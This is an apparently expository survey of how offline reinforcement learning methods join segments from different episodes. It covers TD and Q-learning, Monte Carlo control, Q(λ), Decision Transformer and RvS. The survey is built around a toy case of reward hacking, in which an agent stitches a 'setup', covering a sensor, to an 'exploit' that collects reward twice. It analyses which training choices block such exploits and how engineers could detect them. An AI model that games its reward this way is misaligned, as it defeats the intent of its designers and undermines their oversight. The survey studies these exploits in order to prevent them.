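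The learner may fail to recognise the waypoint if its state includes everything that has happened so far, since covering the sensor and finding it covered then count as different states. Engineers often use such histories when the agent can't observe everything relevant. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, work out the cost of this for a pessimistic learner. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most about

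√(C K H³ / N) + C K H² / N

where N is the size of the dataset, H is the length of an episode, and C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. K is the number of possible histories, and it is the problem. With ten possible observations per step there are already a million sequences of six observations, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

But this is a worst case, and a learner can avoid it by compressing histories into a much smaller set of summaries. K then becomes the number of summaries, though inaccurate summaries add an error term. Hong and colleagues encourage this compression with an extra training objective that makes the network represent two histories similarly when they lead to similar rewards and next steps. In a maze that the agent saw only through first-person images, the objective raised the average reward on the harder version of the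 task from 0.43 to 0.58. In the word game Wordle, it made almost no difference (−2.19 instead of −2.21), apparently because ordinary training had already produced suitable summaries. So giving a network the full history makes stitching harder but doesn't reliably prevent it.

Value does not propagate back through the waypoint w if the learner optimises each action only for its immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues build their training method, MONA, on this idea, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. The setup is then worth −0.1 whatever happens in w. When γ is between 0 and 1, the result depends on how soon the exploit follows the setup. If it follows one step later, the agent prefers the setup when −0.1 + 3γ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.37. With γ = 0.9, the exploit can come up to nine steps after the setup, if the steps in between carry no penalty. At ten steps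 the setup is worth only about 0.95, so the agent chooses the honest option. A shorter optimisation horizon therefore blocks exploits whose reward comes late but leaves the quick ones.

The assumption about the better action matters because the value of w depends on what the agent expects to do there. If it expects to exploit with probability q, the setup is worth −0.1 + 3q without discounting, so q must also exceed 0.37 for the agent to choose the setup. In the data, agents in w exploited one time in six. If a rule lets the learned policy choose any action at most twice as often as the recorded agents did, q is at most one in three and the setup is worth at most 0.9. The agent then stays honest, even though its data contain both segments and its estimates are correct for the policy it is allowed to follow.

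The condition that the exploit actually yields reward determines whether the sequence works, while the other four determine whether the agent learns it. This condition fails when two states look alike to the learner but the exploit works in only one of them, as with the faulty sensor in the earlier example. The agent still covers the sensor even when the exploit fails. Cheikhi and Russo point out the same risk in their web shop example. If customers who arrive from one version of the page are much less likely to buy, a single value for the checkout page is wrong for them, and TD learning is biased.

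Describing the state differently does not obviously solve this. A description that leaves out more of the past could treat different situations as the same, while one detailed enough to separate every setup from every exploit would lose much of the benefit of TD learning on legitimate tasks. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learner should balance these two problems.

### Exploration, planning and luck

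An agent can arrive at the same exploit without stitching, and exploration is the most familiar way. Suppose a Monte Carlo learner has trained on the 110 episodes and now continues online from s0, picking one of the two actions at random in a tenth of its decisions. It favors the honest action, but it takes the setup by chance in 5 percent of episodes and then usually exploits, because it has already learned the value of exploiting in w. Each such episode returns 2.9. After roughly 600 episodes, these returns outweigh the fifty old returns of −0.1, and the agent starts to prefer the setup.

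Stitching and exploration differ in the order of events. With exploration, the agent's preference changes only after complete exploits enter the data, while a stitching agent prefers the setup before any complete exploit exists. Once a stitching agent acts on this preference online, it records complete exploits too, so someone who looks only at the final data can't tell whether the preference or the exploits came first.

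Planning with a learned model makes the join between trajectories explicit. *BATS* (Char, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) starts from a graph of the recorded states and transitions. Because continuous states hardly ever repeat, this graph offers "little to no choice" of action at each state. The algorithm looks for pairs of states that might be worth connecting and uses a learned model of the environment to find a short sequence of actions from one to the other. If the predicted endpoint is close enough to the target, it adds a link, with a penalty for the remaining gap. It then computes exact values on the enlarged graph.

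*Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rewrites the dataset. Its algorithm replaces a recorded next state with a nearby one if that state has a higher value and the transition is likely enough under the learned models. It then generates a matching action and reward. If it joined a setup to an exploit, the new dataset would contain the complete sequence, and even a Monte Carlo learner could learn it. But an engineer could inspect the added transitions, whereas Q-learning leaves no list of the joins it has made.

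Stitching and planning overlap. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) counts learning from a replay buffer as a kind of planning, since it improves an agent's behaviour through extra computation, without new experience. In practice, a learned model can also predict steps that no agent took, so a planner could come up with a setup that is missing from the data. Q-learning with a table could do this only by accident.

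Such accidents are possible. If the table in the example started at 5 instead of 0, and the data contained no exploiting episodes, the setup's learned value would be 4.9 and the agent would go on to exploit, acting on a value that no reward had corrected. An agent can also reach the waypoint by imitating common behaviour. In one dataset that Brandfonbrener and colleagues built, a return-conditioned learner succeeded because imitating the most common behaviour happened to take it to a place from which the data contained a path to the goal.

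A single successful exploit is weak evidence of stitching. When the agents make a tenth of their decisions at random, the Monte Carlo learner completes the exploit in about 5 percent of episodes before any further training, and the Q-learner in about 90 percent. A better test is to retrain the agent without the episodes that show the exploit and count how often it still performs the setup. That rate should fall from 95 percent to about 5 percent if the agent stitched, and stay the same if it performs the setup out of habit.

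## Learning from whole-episode returns

Monte Carlo learning estimates an action's value only from the returns that agents received after taking that action. So it seems that a Monte Carlo learner must sample the whole exploit, from the setup to the undeserved reward, before it can learn to prefer the setup. If so, training on whole-episode returns would be a simple protection against stitched exploits, and some methods for training language models already use such returns.

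The claim is correct for a learner that stores its values in a table. But it offers less protection than it seems to, because complete exploits can quickly become common once the agent starts to improve, and because training a neural network on the returns from one state also changes its estimates for other states.

### How rare a complete exploit is

In the earlier example, an untrained agent tries the setup in one episode in a hundred and, once in w, exploits one time in a hundred, so one episode in 10,000 from s0 contains both. A dataset needs about 30,000 episodes from s0 to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one complete exploit.

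Suppose that some episodes start in w. A Q-learner needs one setup and one exploit, which can come from different episodes. Each occurs on average once in 100 episodes from the right starting state, so the learner needs roughly 100 episodes from each state. For a 95 percent chance of seeing both, it needs about 370 from each. The gap widens with every further step. If an exploit has three steps with probability 0.01 each, one episode in a million contains all three, while a Q-learner needs roughly 100 episodes from each of three starting states.

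A Monte Carlo learner would still favour honest work after one complete exploit. In 10,000 episodes from s0, the agent takes the setup about 100 times. If 99 of these end in tidying and one in the exploit, the average return is (99 × (−0.1) + 2.9) / 100 = −0.07, far below the return of 1 for honest work. Ten million episodes from the same behaviour policy would give the same estimate, because −0.07 is the true value of the setup for an agent that follows it with the exploit one time in a hundred.

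TD evaluation of that policy would also give −0.07. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes, for a model that predicts whether a robot will succeed, that the Monte Carlo target and an ideal TD target have the same expected value and differ mainly in that the TD target varies less. In the dataset of 110 episodes, the two methods gave the setup different values (−0.1 and 0.4) only because the agents that started in w behaved differently from those that reached it through the setup.

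The variance can still matter a lot, because an agent chooses between actions by the difference in their values. Cheikhi and Russo simulated 2,000 random trajectories through a layered process with five states per layer. At 120 steps, TD's mean squared error for the value of a starting state was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. For the difference between two starting states, TD did up to 100 times better. When rewards are noisy, a Monte Carlo learner may therefore need many complete exploits before it can distinguish the setup's advantage from chance.

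### Improving the policy in w first

All of this assumes that the agent's behaviour stays the same while the data accumulate. In Monte Carlo control it doesn't. *Monte Carlo Methods*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a learner that estimates the values of its current policy from sampled returns, improves the policy, and repeats. In the example, with some episodes starting in w, this leads to the exploration route described earlier, here from an untrained agent:

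1. After about 100 episodes from w, the agent tries the exploit and receives 3. From then on it exploits nearly every time it is in w.
2. In s0 the agent still prefers to be honest, but it takes the setup about once in 100 episodes as part of its random exploration.
3. The next time it does so, it arrives in w and almost surely exploits, for a return of 2.9.

The first complete exploit therefore arrives after roughly 200 episodes instead of 10,000. The untrained agent completes the exploit in one in 10,000 episodes, but this rate rises as soon as the agent learns what to do in w. If no episodes start in w, the Monte Carlo learner has to wait about 10,000 episodes, but so does the Q-learner, because it also has to see the exploit once.

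Longer chains work the same way. The agent learns the last step first, then the step before it, and so on back to s0. If episodes start at every waypoint, each step takes about 100 more episodes, so the total grows linearly with chain length.

Monte Carlo control is still slower because a Q-learner can replay a setup from long before the exploit was discovered, while a Monte Carlo learner has to take the setup again. Low returns from earlier setups also reduce the Monte Carlo learner's estimate. If it averages all returns and m earlier setups ended in tidying, it needs more than about 0.58m complete exploits before it prefers the setup. A constant step size reduces the weight of old returns faster. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of −0.1, the setup's estimated value is 2.9 − 3 × 0.9^k after k complete exploits, which exceeds 1 from the fifth exploit on.

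Those five episodes are logged with a return of 2.9 each, while honest work earns 1. An engineer who checks unusually high returns can therefore find them before the agent's preference changes.

For decades, it was unclear whether Monte Carlo control always reaches the best policy. The version usually studied in theory starts each episode with a randomly chosen state and action, and Sutton and Barto called its convergence "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning." Wang and Ross (2020), in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, proved that it converges if the best policy never revisits a state within an episode. The example with s0 and w meets this condition, so a Monte Carlo learner with random starts will eventually find the exploit there.

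Without that condition the algorithm can fail. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, built a three-state problem in which "move" earns 1, "stay" earns nothing, and the episode ends with probability 0.1 after each action. The best policy is to always move, which is worth about 5.3 with γ = 0.9. But in 99.6 percent of their runs, the estimated values of both actions settled at about 1.6 in every state.

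The cause was averaging combined with a specially designed schedule of starting points. With averaging, the more often the learner has updated an action, the smaller the next update is. The schedule updated "move" more often, so whenever chance led the learner to the right policy, its estimates for "stay" rose faster and caught up. For the version that updates only the first action of each episode, Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that the problem is fixed by a different learning rate, which divides by the probability of starting with that action in that state.

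An exploit that loops, such as circling the lagoon in CoastRunners, doesn't meet the condition in Wang and Ross's proof, so Monte Carlo control might miss it. It might equally miss the intended behaviour, because the failure doesn't depend on whether the agent earns its reward in the intended way.

### Between Monte Carlo and Q-learning

Many methods lie somewhere between the two. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes the range in terms of n-step targets, from n = 1, the most extreme form of bootstrapping, to n = ∞, which is Monte Carlo. Write G_n for the n-step target that bootstraps from the best action. The λ-return is a weighted average of all these targets:

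(1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …)

For a recorded setup followed by tidying, G₁ is 2.9 and every longer target is −0.1, because the episode ends with the tidying. G₁ has weight 1 − λ and the longer targets together have weight λ, which gives the earlier value of 2.9 − 3λ and its threshold of about 0.63.

This version of the method is called Peng's Q(λ). In *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*, Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021) proved that if the behaviour policy stays fixed, the method converges to the values of the best policy that copies the recorded behaviour with probability λ at each step and chooses freely otherwise. With a high λ, the agent therefore values the setup as if it would probably go on to tidy, as the recorded agents did.

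The result depends on how the data were generated. If a single policy had produced all the data and exploited on one in six visits to w, the copied behaviour would include some exploiting. The setup would then be worth 2.9 − 2.5λ, and the threshold would rise to 0.76.

Watkins's Q(λ) and a method called Retrace "cut traces", which is the name for dropping observed rewards once the recorded action departs from the learned policy. With these methods, λ makes no difference in this example:

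| λ | Uncut, the 110 episodes | Uncut, a single behaviour policy | Cut traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.65 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Longer chains are more sensitive to λ, because the value is multiplied by 1 − λ at every join. In the earlier chain of three setups and an exploit, each from its own episodes, the first setup beats honest work only if λ is below about 0.26. This assumes that the recorded agents tidied up after each setup.

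An engineer could get this protection unintentionally by choosing Peng's Q(λ) for its performance, since Kozuno and colleagues found that it often outperformed methods that cut traces in simulated control tasks. But the protection lasts only as long as the data stay fixed. If the behaviour policy slowly follows the learned one, the method becomes Monte Carlo control with some bootstrapping, and Kozuno and colleagues proved that it then reaches an optimal policy. In the example, the recorded agents would begin to exploit in w, and every target for the setup would then be 2.9 whatever the value of λ.

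A method can drop one-step TD updates without going back to observed returns. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) developed Transitive Reinforcement Learning for agents that must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It relies on the triangle inequality, which here means that the shortest route from a state s to a goal g is never longer than the shortest route that passes through another state w. Because the method splits routes at such intermediate states, the number of recursions it needs grows, in principle, with the logarithm of the trajectory's length. A 1,000-step trajectory would need about 10, compared with about 1,000 for one-step TD. The method still builds estimates from other estimates, so for stitching it belongs with the bootstrapping methods, although *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) presents it as an alternative to TD.

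### When Monte Carlo keeps up with TD

Monte Carlo training would be of little use as a safeguard if it made agents much worse at their tasks. Until about 2018 the usual view was that it did, based mostly on small problems with tables or linear models. Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this view with deep networks in *TD or not TD* (2018). In their main task, an agent collected health kits in a three-dimensional maze seen only through first-person images. They compared TD methods with a Monte Carlo method that counted rewards up to 32 steps ahead.

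The Monte Carlo method did as well as the best TD method when kits were rare, and better when the reward was delayed. In the version with the fewest kits, an agent moving at random found one every 6,440 steps on average. Even a human player needed 44 steps per kit, which is longer than the method's 32-step horizon. Amiranashvili and colleagues believe the method still worked because Monte Carlo training is good at teaching a network to process images, since its targets are observed rewards rather than the network's own estimates.

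TD was clearly better when the only useful signal came at the end of the episode. When a single kit ended the episode, the Monte Carlo method scored 43.3 and the best TD method scored 75.9. TD also did better in simple grid worlds. The Monte Carlo method was ahead when the images were varied and complicated, which fits the explanation about image processing. To check that explanation, the researchers trained the image-processing layers with one method, froze them, and retrained the rest of the network on a combat task. A Q-learning agent scored 31.8 with layers from Monte Carlo training and 18.0 with layers from TD training.

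So a designer may well choose Monte Carlo training on its merits. But these experiments don't test stitching, because the agents could practise the complete task throughout.

### Monte Carlo learners that stitch anyway

Bortkiewicz and colleagues kept the complete task out of training. Their agents pushed boxes to target positions on a small grid, and an attempt succeeded only if every box ended up on a target. Each agent trained online on 500 million transitions, in episodes of 100 steps, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

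They compared three methods. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. C-learning trains a classifier to predict whether the agent will reach a given state later. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns similar representations for a state-action pair and the states that follow it in the same trajectory. CRL is a Monte Carlo method, while DQN and C-learning each have a TD version and a Monte Carlo version.

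In the Quarters setting, described earlier, agents that have practised moves between neighbouring quarters must take the boxes to the diagonally opposite one. The practised moves share a waypoint, as the setup and exploit do in the 110 episodes. DQN, a TD method, was nearly perfect with one box but fell to 0 percent with four. Two Monte Carlo methods, CRL and a version of C-learning, did much worse than DQN with one box and had no real success with more.

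Results differed in the Few-to-Many setting, where some boxes were already on their targets in every training episode but none were in the test. CRL still did well in the test with four boxes, though it had only ever needed to move three of them in training. In another comparison with three boxes, one of them already in place during training, every method except the Monte Carlo version of DQN did only slightly or moderately worse in the test than in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think this version failed mainly because it explored poorly.

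Bortkiewicz and colleagues then replaced the critic, the network that estimates values, with a much larger one, going from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024. The gap between training and testing narrowed for both methods, and they conclude that the size of the critic matters more for stitching than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested the larger critics only in the Few-to-Many setting, so that conclusion may not hold in other settings. The study does not show that a larger critic would let a Monte Carlo method join two segments at a shared waypoint, which the exploit in the 110 episodes requires. They also list other limitations. The grid world is simple and has few actions, the rewards are sparse, and they compared only a few methods. They also chose actions directly from the critic's estimates, so they could not study stitching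 by a separately trained policy.

*Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, apparently a revised version of the study, keeps the main finding and states that Monte Carlo methods "often" stitch. Its abstract no longer ranks network size above the choice of method, and reports that TD keeps a slight advantage, which narrows as networks grow.

Other work from 2026 also suggests, though less directly, that stitching is possible without TD. *MSPR* reports results on a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze after training on short fragments. CRL scored 53 and a goal-conditioned form of Q-learning scored 34. But plain imitation scored 45, so much of CRL's score may not come from learned values, and a value-based method with subgoals scored 93. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026)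 describes a planner that generates subgoals without passing values back from state to state. The planner could combine fragments in several tasks, but the same value-based method still did better in some of the mazes.

*QHyer* (2026) estimates action values without bootstrapping and shows an agent crossing a maze along a path made of segments from different regions. This is weaker evidence of stitching than it looks, because the maze belongs to D4RL, where Ghugare and colleagues found that most start-goal pairs already occur together in the training data.

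### What a network can carry without bootstrapping

A network trained on observed returns has no explicit mechanism for joining episodes, but it gives similar estimates for situations it represents similarly. If it represents a setup in s0 much like an exploit in w, perhaps because both involve a covered sensor, the exploit's return will also raise the estimated value of the setup.

This would not be enough in the 110 episodes. In the extreme case, the network cannot tell the two apart and gives both the average of their sixty returns. The setup would then be worth (50 × (−0.1) + 10 × 3) / 60, or about 0.42, and the agent would stay honest because the fifty low returns from setups bring the average down. With only 18 setups in the data, the average would be just above 1 and the agent would choose the setup, even though no episode contained the whole exploit. A network that was better at telling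 the two apart would give the setup a value closer to −0.1 in both cases.

The original claim is therefore guaranteed only for a Monte Carlo learner that uses a table, which must sample the whole exploit. A learner that uses a network may only need to sample something the network represents similarly. Training on whole-episode returns thus makes a stitched exploit less likely but doesn't rule it out. The protection should be strongest where the data contain many setups that did not lead to a completed exploit. It should be weakest where setups are rare or the agent meets a new situation, because the network then has few returns to correct its estimates.

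The box experiments don't show how often this would happen with a flawed reward. Their agents received the goal as an input and practised reaching many different goals, so a network could learn what moving one more box has in common with the moves it had already learned. But a setup and an exploit need not resemble each other. Covering a sensor and collecting a reward twice, for example, are different skills, and a network may not connect them unless something in its training passes value from one to the other.

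## Decision Transformer and other return-conditioned methods

A Monte Carlo learner uses whole-episode returns to estimate the value of actions. Return-conditioned methods instead use supervised learning to learn which actions preceded which returns, and an engineer then gives the trained policy a high target return. These methods don't pass value from one state to another, so they have no obvious way to join a setup from one episode to an exploit from another. They have attracted a lot of interest for fixed datasets because supervised learning is simpler and more stable than Q-learning with neural networks.

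### Training and use

Decision Transformer dates from 2021 and uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

1. Compute the return for every step of every recorded trajectory.
2. Write each trajectory as a sequence of return, state, action, next return, next state, next action, and so on.
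3. Train the network to predict each action from the recent returns, states and earlier actions. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action.
4. To use the network, choose a target return for the starting state and let the network pick an action.
5. Subtract the reward received from the target, and repeat until the episode ends. A target of 10 becomes 9 after a reward of 1.

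RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), also from 2021, is simpler. Its network takes the current state and the target as input, but no history. The target is the desired return divided by the number of steps left.

An even simpler method is behaviour cloning on the best trajectories, which means training a network to imitate perhaps the top 10 percent by return. In the earlier example with 110 episodes, these are the ten that exploited in w and one honest episode. The resulting agent is honest in s0 and would exploit in w, but it never reaches w because the filter drops the fifty setup episodes, which have the lowest returns.

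### The policy that infinite data would give

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training recovers P(a | s, g), the probability that a recorded agent took action a, given that it was in state s and went on to receive return g. By Bayes' rule, this equals P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s). The first factor is the behaviour policy β. If f(s) is the target return in state s, the learned policy is therefore, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues show,

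π_f(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(f(s) | s, a) / P(f(s) | s)

The policy starts from how often the recorded agents took each action in a given state. It then makes an action more likely if the target return followed that action more often than average for that state.

In s0, half the recorded agents were honest and half took the setup:

| Target in s0 | Its frequency after honest | Its frequency after setup | Its frequency overall | Learned action |
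| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | honest |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | setup |
| 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The best return recorded from s0 is 1, and with that as its target return, the agent takes the honest action. With a target of −0.1, it takes the setup action, but the reward of −0.1 leaves a target of 0 in w, so it then tidies. The full exploit has a return of 2.9, but no recorded trajectory from s0 has that return, so the formula divides zero by zero.

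A neural network still produces an action when the target is 2.9, and an engineer might well choose that target. People often set targets above the recorded returns in the hope of improving on the data, and 2.9 is below the highest return in this dataset, which is 3, although no agent that started in s0 received it. Nguyen and colleagues tested targets above the recorded returns on a simulated walking robot. With a dataset of mostly poor trajectories, the performance of RvS fell sharply once the target exceeded the recorded range, while Decision Transformer's held steady. They suspected that a transformer can ignore a target outside its training data. When they merged the target and the state into a single input so that the network could not ignore the target, Decision Transformer's performance fell too.

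An agent that ignores the target in s0 can still complete the exploit. If the policy sees only the current state and the remaining target, and falls back on the recorded behaviour when the target is unfamiliar, it takes the setup half the time. The setup's reward of −0.1 raises the remaining target from 2.9 to 3. In the recorded data, a return of 3 from w always came from the exploit, so the agent completes the exploit in half its episodes. A policy that also reads the history is less likely to do this, because every recorded agent that had taken the setup went on to tidy.

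Return-conditioned methods are also quick to copy an exploit that someone has recorded in full. In the earlier case of 10,000 episodes with a single complete exploit, the Monte Carlo learner stayed honest. Under the formula above, a target of 2.9 gives the setup with certainty, since nothing else ever preceded that return. (A network might not learn this from one episode in 10,000.)

The same mechanism makes these methods favor actions that reached a high return only by luck. In an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives a reward slightly below 1, while the other rarely gives 1 and otherwise gives 0. If the first action's reward is 0.99 and the second succeeds one time in a hundred, an agent conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses the second and averages 0.01.

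### What the guarantee requires

Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) prove that the agent gets roughly the return it is asked for under three assumptions:

- The target return occurs in the data with probability at least α from every starting state.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. At each step, the chance that the reward or next state differs from the usual one is at most ε.
- The target is consistent, meaning that it falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

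For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is then bounded by

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

where f(s₁) is the target at the start and J(π_f) is the expected return of the resulting policy. With H = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2. In a deterministic environment ε is 0, so the agent receives exactly the target, provided the target occurs in the data. In the 110 episodes this holds for a target of 1. For 2.9, α is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

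Even a return that occurs in the data can be too rare to learn from. In the four-state example mentioned earlier, the agent first chooses between two branches. Each rewarded step on the good branch gives a reward of 1, but the recorded agents took that step only one time in ten. Each rewarded step on the bad branch gives 0.5, and they took that step half the time. A return of k needs k rewarded steps on the good branch and 2k on the bad one, with probabilities proportional to 0.1^k and 0.25^k. For k = 5, the bad branch is about 98 times more likely, so conditioning on a return of 5 leads the agent to choose the bad branch.

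The bad branch can reach returns up to H/2, so only a higher return is useful, and an engineer would need on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes to see one.

A similar problem appeared in a simulation where a point moved at random in a plane. It received a reward of 1 for each step inside a goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around it. Most random paths that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any had a positive return, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to achieve one. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, these methods did well, but not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-learning method for fixed datasets.

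### Tests that require joining two segments

More data would eventually fix a shortage of good returns, but it would not supply a combination that no recorded policy ever produces. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a three-state counterexample that has nearly the same structure as s0 and w. One group of agents starts in the first state and takes each of two actions half the time. One of these actions leads to a second state, where this group always takes an action that gives no reward. Another group starts elsewhere, reaches the same second state and takes the action that gives a reward of 1.

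Every return recorded from the first state is 0, so the policy is undefined there for a target of 1. With a target of 0, it takes the right first action half the time and then takes the worthless second one. An engineer could get the reward half the time by setting the target to 0 for the first action and 1 afterwards, but this breaks the consistency rule, and in practice nobody sets targets that way. It also fails if the policy conditions on the history.

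In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version of the counterexample for methods that use only the current state and the return. They construct two environments with different rewards that produce identical sets of states, returns and actions. A learner that receives only those sets can't distinguish the environments, so in at least one of them its return is at least 1/2 below the best possible. This holds even when the data contain every action in every state.

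To test whether a neural network could still generalise to a combination it had not seen, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two datasets in a simple space with a wall. In "stitch-easy", some trajectories lead up from the starting area without reaching the goal, and others lead from the left side to the goal. On this dataset, RvS did almost as well as the value-learning methods. Decision Transformer failed completely, because every history in the data that began in the starting area continued to the top.

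In "stitch-hard", a third set of trajectories leads from the starting area to the right, and this becomes the most common behaviour there. RvS did no better on this version than imitation of the best trajectories. Its success on the easy version had come from imitating the most common behaviour.

TD3+BC also performed poorly on stitch-hard, although it learns values by bootstrapping. It also penalises the policy for departing from recorded actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that this penalty and unstable training both contributed to the poor performance. So bootstrapping doesn't guarantee stitching if the final policy has to stay close to common behaviour.

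Zhou and colleagues ran a test closer to a setup and an exploit. They reused three simulated robot tasks from Singh and colleagues, including the one with the closed drawer. Decision Transformer never succeeded on any of them. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that lowers the values of actions the data cover poorly, succeeded in 11 to 34 percent of trials. Imitating all the data succeeded in 61 percent of trials on one task, which again shows how far an agent can get by following the recorded behaviour.

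These failures seem to contradict earlier reports. Decision Transformer presented experiments in which its model stitched trajectories, and RvS matched or beat value learning on the D4RL mazes. But Ghugare and colleagues (2024) found that those mazes hardly test for stitching.

Ghugare and colleagues therefore collected new data in the same mazes. Each recorded policy stayed within its own region, while the tests required routes from one region to another. The experiments used three maze sizes, with either a simple moving point or a four-legged robot. Decision Transformer and RvS both struggled, and Ghugare and colleagues attributed their few successes to accidental regularities in the data.

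Training Decision Transformer on ten times as much data (10 million steps) improved its stitching very little, and adding layers had no effect. Larger critics did help in the later box-moving experiments, but those networks estimated how likely an action was to reach a goal, whereas Decision Transformer only predicts actions.

Another task, which used returns instead of goals, required an agent to collect two keys and go back to its starting point, with a reward of 1 for each key. One recorded policy always fetched the first key and another always fetched the second, so no episode returned 2. The researchers then asked the trained agent for a return of 2. Neither key is a setup, since each gives its reward immediately, but the target return is missing from these data, just as 2.9 is missing from the 110 episodes.

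### When value learning is worth the trouble

Engineers could avoid stitched exploits by using return-conditioned methods or imitation instead of value learning, if those methods always worked well enough. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares offline reinforcement learning with imitation and finds that which works better depends on the data and the task.

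Value learning offers no advantage over imitation if the data come from a perfect expert and the task has no special structure. It is preferable when the agent will start from different states than the expert did, or when only a few "critical" states require a precise action. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but must grasp it carefully. With value learning, the agent can use the rewards to learn where precision matters, whereas imitation copies the expert everywhere.

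Noisy data favour value learning even more. Kumar and colleagues prove that imitation's worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task, H, while that of a conservative value learner can grow with √H if the noisy data cover the important states. On three robot tasks, imitation of expert data succeeded in 15 to 33 percent of trials. CQL succeeded in 86 to 92 percent with the same amount of noisier data. (Without careful tuning, CQL was often no better than imitation when both used expert data.)

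They also compare one round of policy improvement with several. Several rounds help most when the recorded agents rarely took the best actions and parts of their trajectories can be combined. The 110 episodes are an example, because the agent took the setup only after a second round. Engineers with mixed, noisy data therefore have the most reason to choose full value learning, and their data are also the most likely to contain a setup and an exploit in separate episodes.

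### Repairs that bring stitching back

Researchers have tried to make return-conditioned and goal-conditioned methods stitch trajectories while keeping them simple. We can use the 110 episodes to check what each modification would do with an exploit.

Ghugare and colleagues propose temporal data augmentation for agents that receive a goal state. Each training example consists of a state, an action and a goal that the recorded agent later reached. The method groups similar states into clusters, picks another trajectory that passes through the goal's cluster, and replaces the goal with a later state from that trajectory. The action stays the same because the first part of the route hasn't changed.

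This improved RvS on five of the six mazes without images and on all four image-based tasks, including the one with two keys. The method depends on a sensible measure of similarity between states, and each swap joins trajectories at only one point.

Suppose a training example shows the setup in s0 with w as its goal. Some exploiting episodes also pass through w, so the method can replace that goal with the state in which the exploit has succeeded. The example then trains the agent to perform the setup in s0 when its goal is that state. To carry out the exploit, however, the agent would have to be given that goal, and an engineer who recognised it as the result of an exploit would presumably not choose it.

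Q-learning Decision Transformer (2023) first runs Q-learning on the dataset, then relabels the recorded returns with the learned values and trains a Decision Transformer on the result. In the example, Q-learning gives the setup a value of 2.9, so the setup's label in s0 becomes 2.9 and conditioning on that return produces the setup.

In w the remaining target is 3, which only the exploit's label matches. A policy given only the current state and this target would therefore choose the exploit. A transformer that reads the full history might not, since no agent in the data exploited after a setup. Elastic Decision Transformer, another 2023 fix, addresses this by shortening the history when earlier steps were poor. If it dropped the setup from the history in w, this agent's history would look the same as that of agents that started there.

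In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) set the target return at each step to the highest return that any recorded agent obtained from the current state, instead of subtracting the reward received from the previous target. They prove that in a deterministic environment this does at least as well as any target updated by subtraction.

On the 110 episodes, the basic method would still be honest. It conditions on a return of 1 in s0 and would condition on 3 in w, but the agent never reaches w. However, Liu and colleagues showed the method stitching in a small maze where every trajectory from the test's starting point led towards the crossing, so that, as in stitch-easy, the agent had no other common behaviour to follow instead.

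The method must also estimate the best return, and how it does so affects how rare a success it can use. When 10 percent of the trajectories reached the goal, stitching worked with the 95th percentile of returns but not the 85th. When only 1 percent reached it, stitching worked with the 99th percentile but not the 90th. In w, where one visit in six ended in the exploit, any percentile above the 83rd would give a target of 3.

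A multi-step version goes further by relabelling each trajectory from back to front, over several passes:

new return = reward + max(best return from the next state, return in this trajectory)

For a setup followed by tidying, this gives −0.1 + max(3, 0) = 2.9. The best return from s0 is then 2.9, so the agent takes the setup. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, H − 1 passes lead to the best policy that uses only recorded actions. As they acknowledge, this closely resembles the Q-learning update, although each pass uses labels from the previous one instead of a separately learned value function.

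The method could block the exploit because it keeps separate best returns for the same state at different time steps. The agents that took the setup reached w at the second step, while the exploiting agents were there at the first. The best return from w at the second step is therefore 0, and relabelling changes nothing. Relabelling joins the setup to the exploit only if the engineer removes time from the state or if some agents also exploited at the second step.

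The versions without learned values improved little on tasks where return-conditioned methods trailed value learning the most. On a medium-sized D4RL maze with varied data, Decision Transformer scored 0, the basic method scored at most 3.4, and the same method with a learned Q-function scored about 50. Since these mazes don't isolate stitching, the Q-function may have helped in other ways too.

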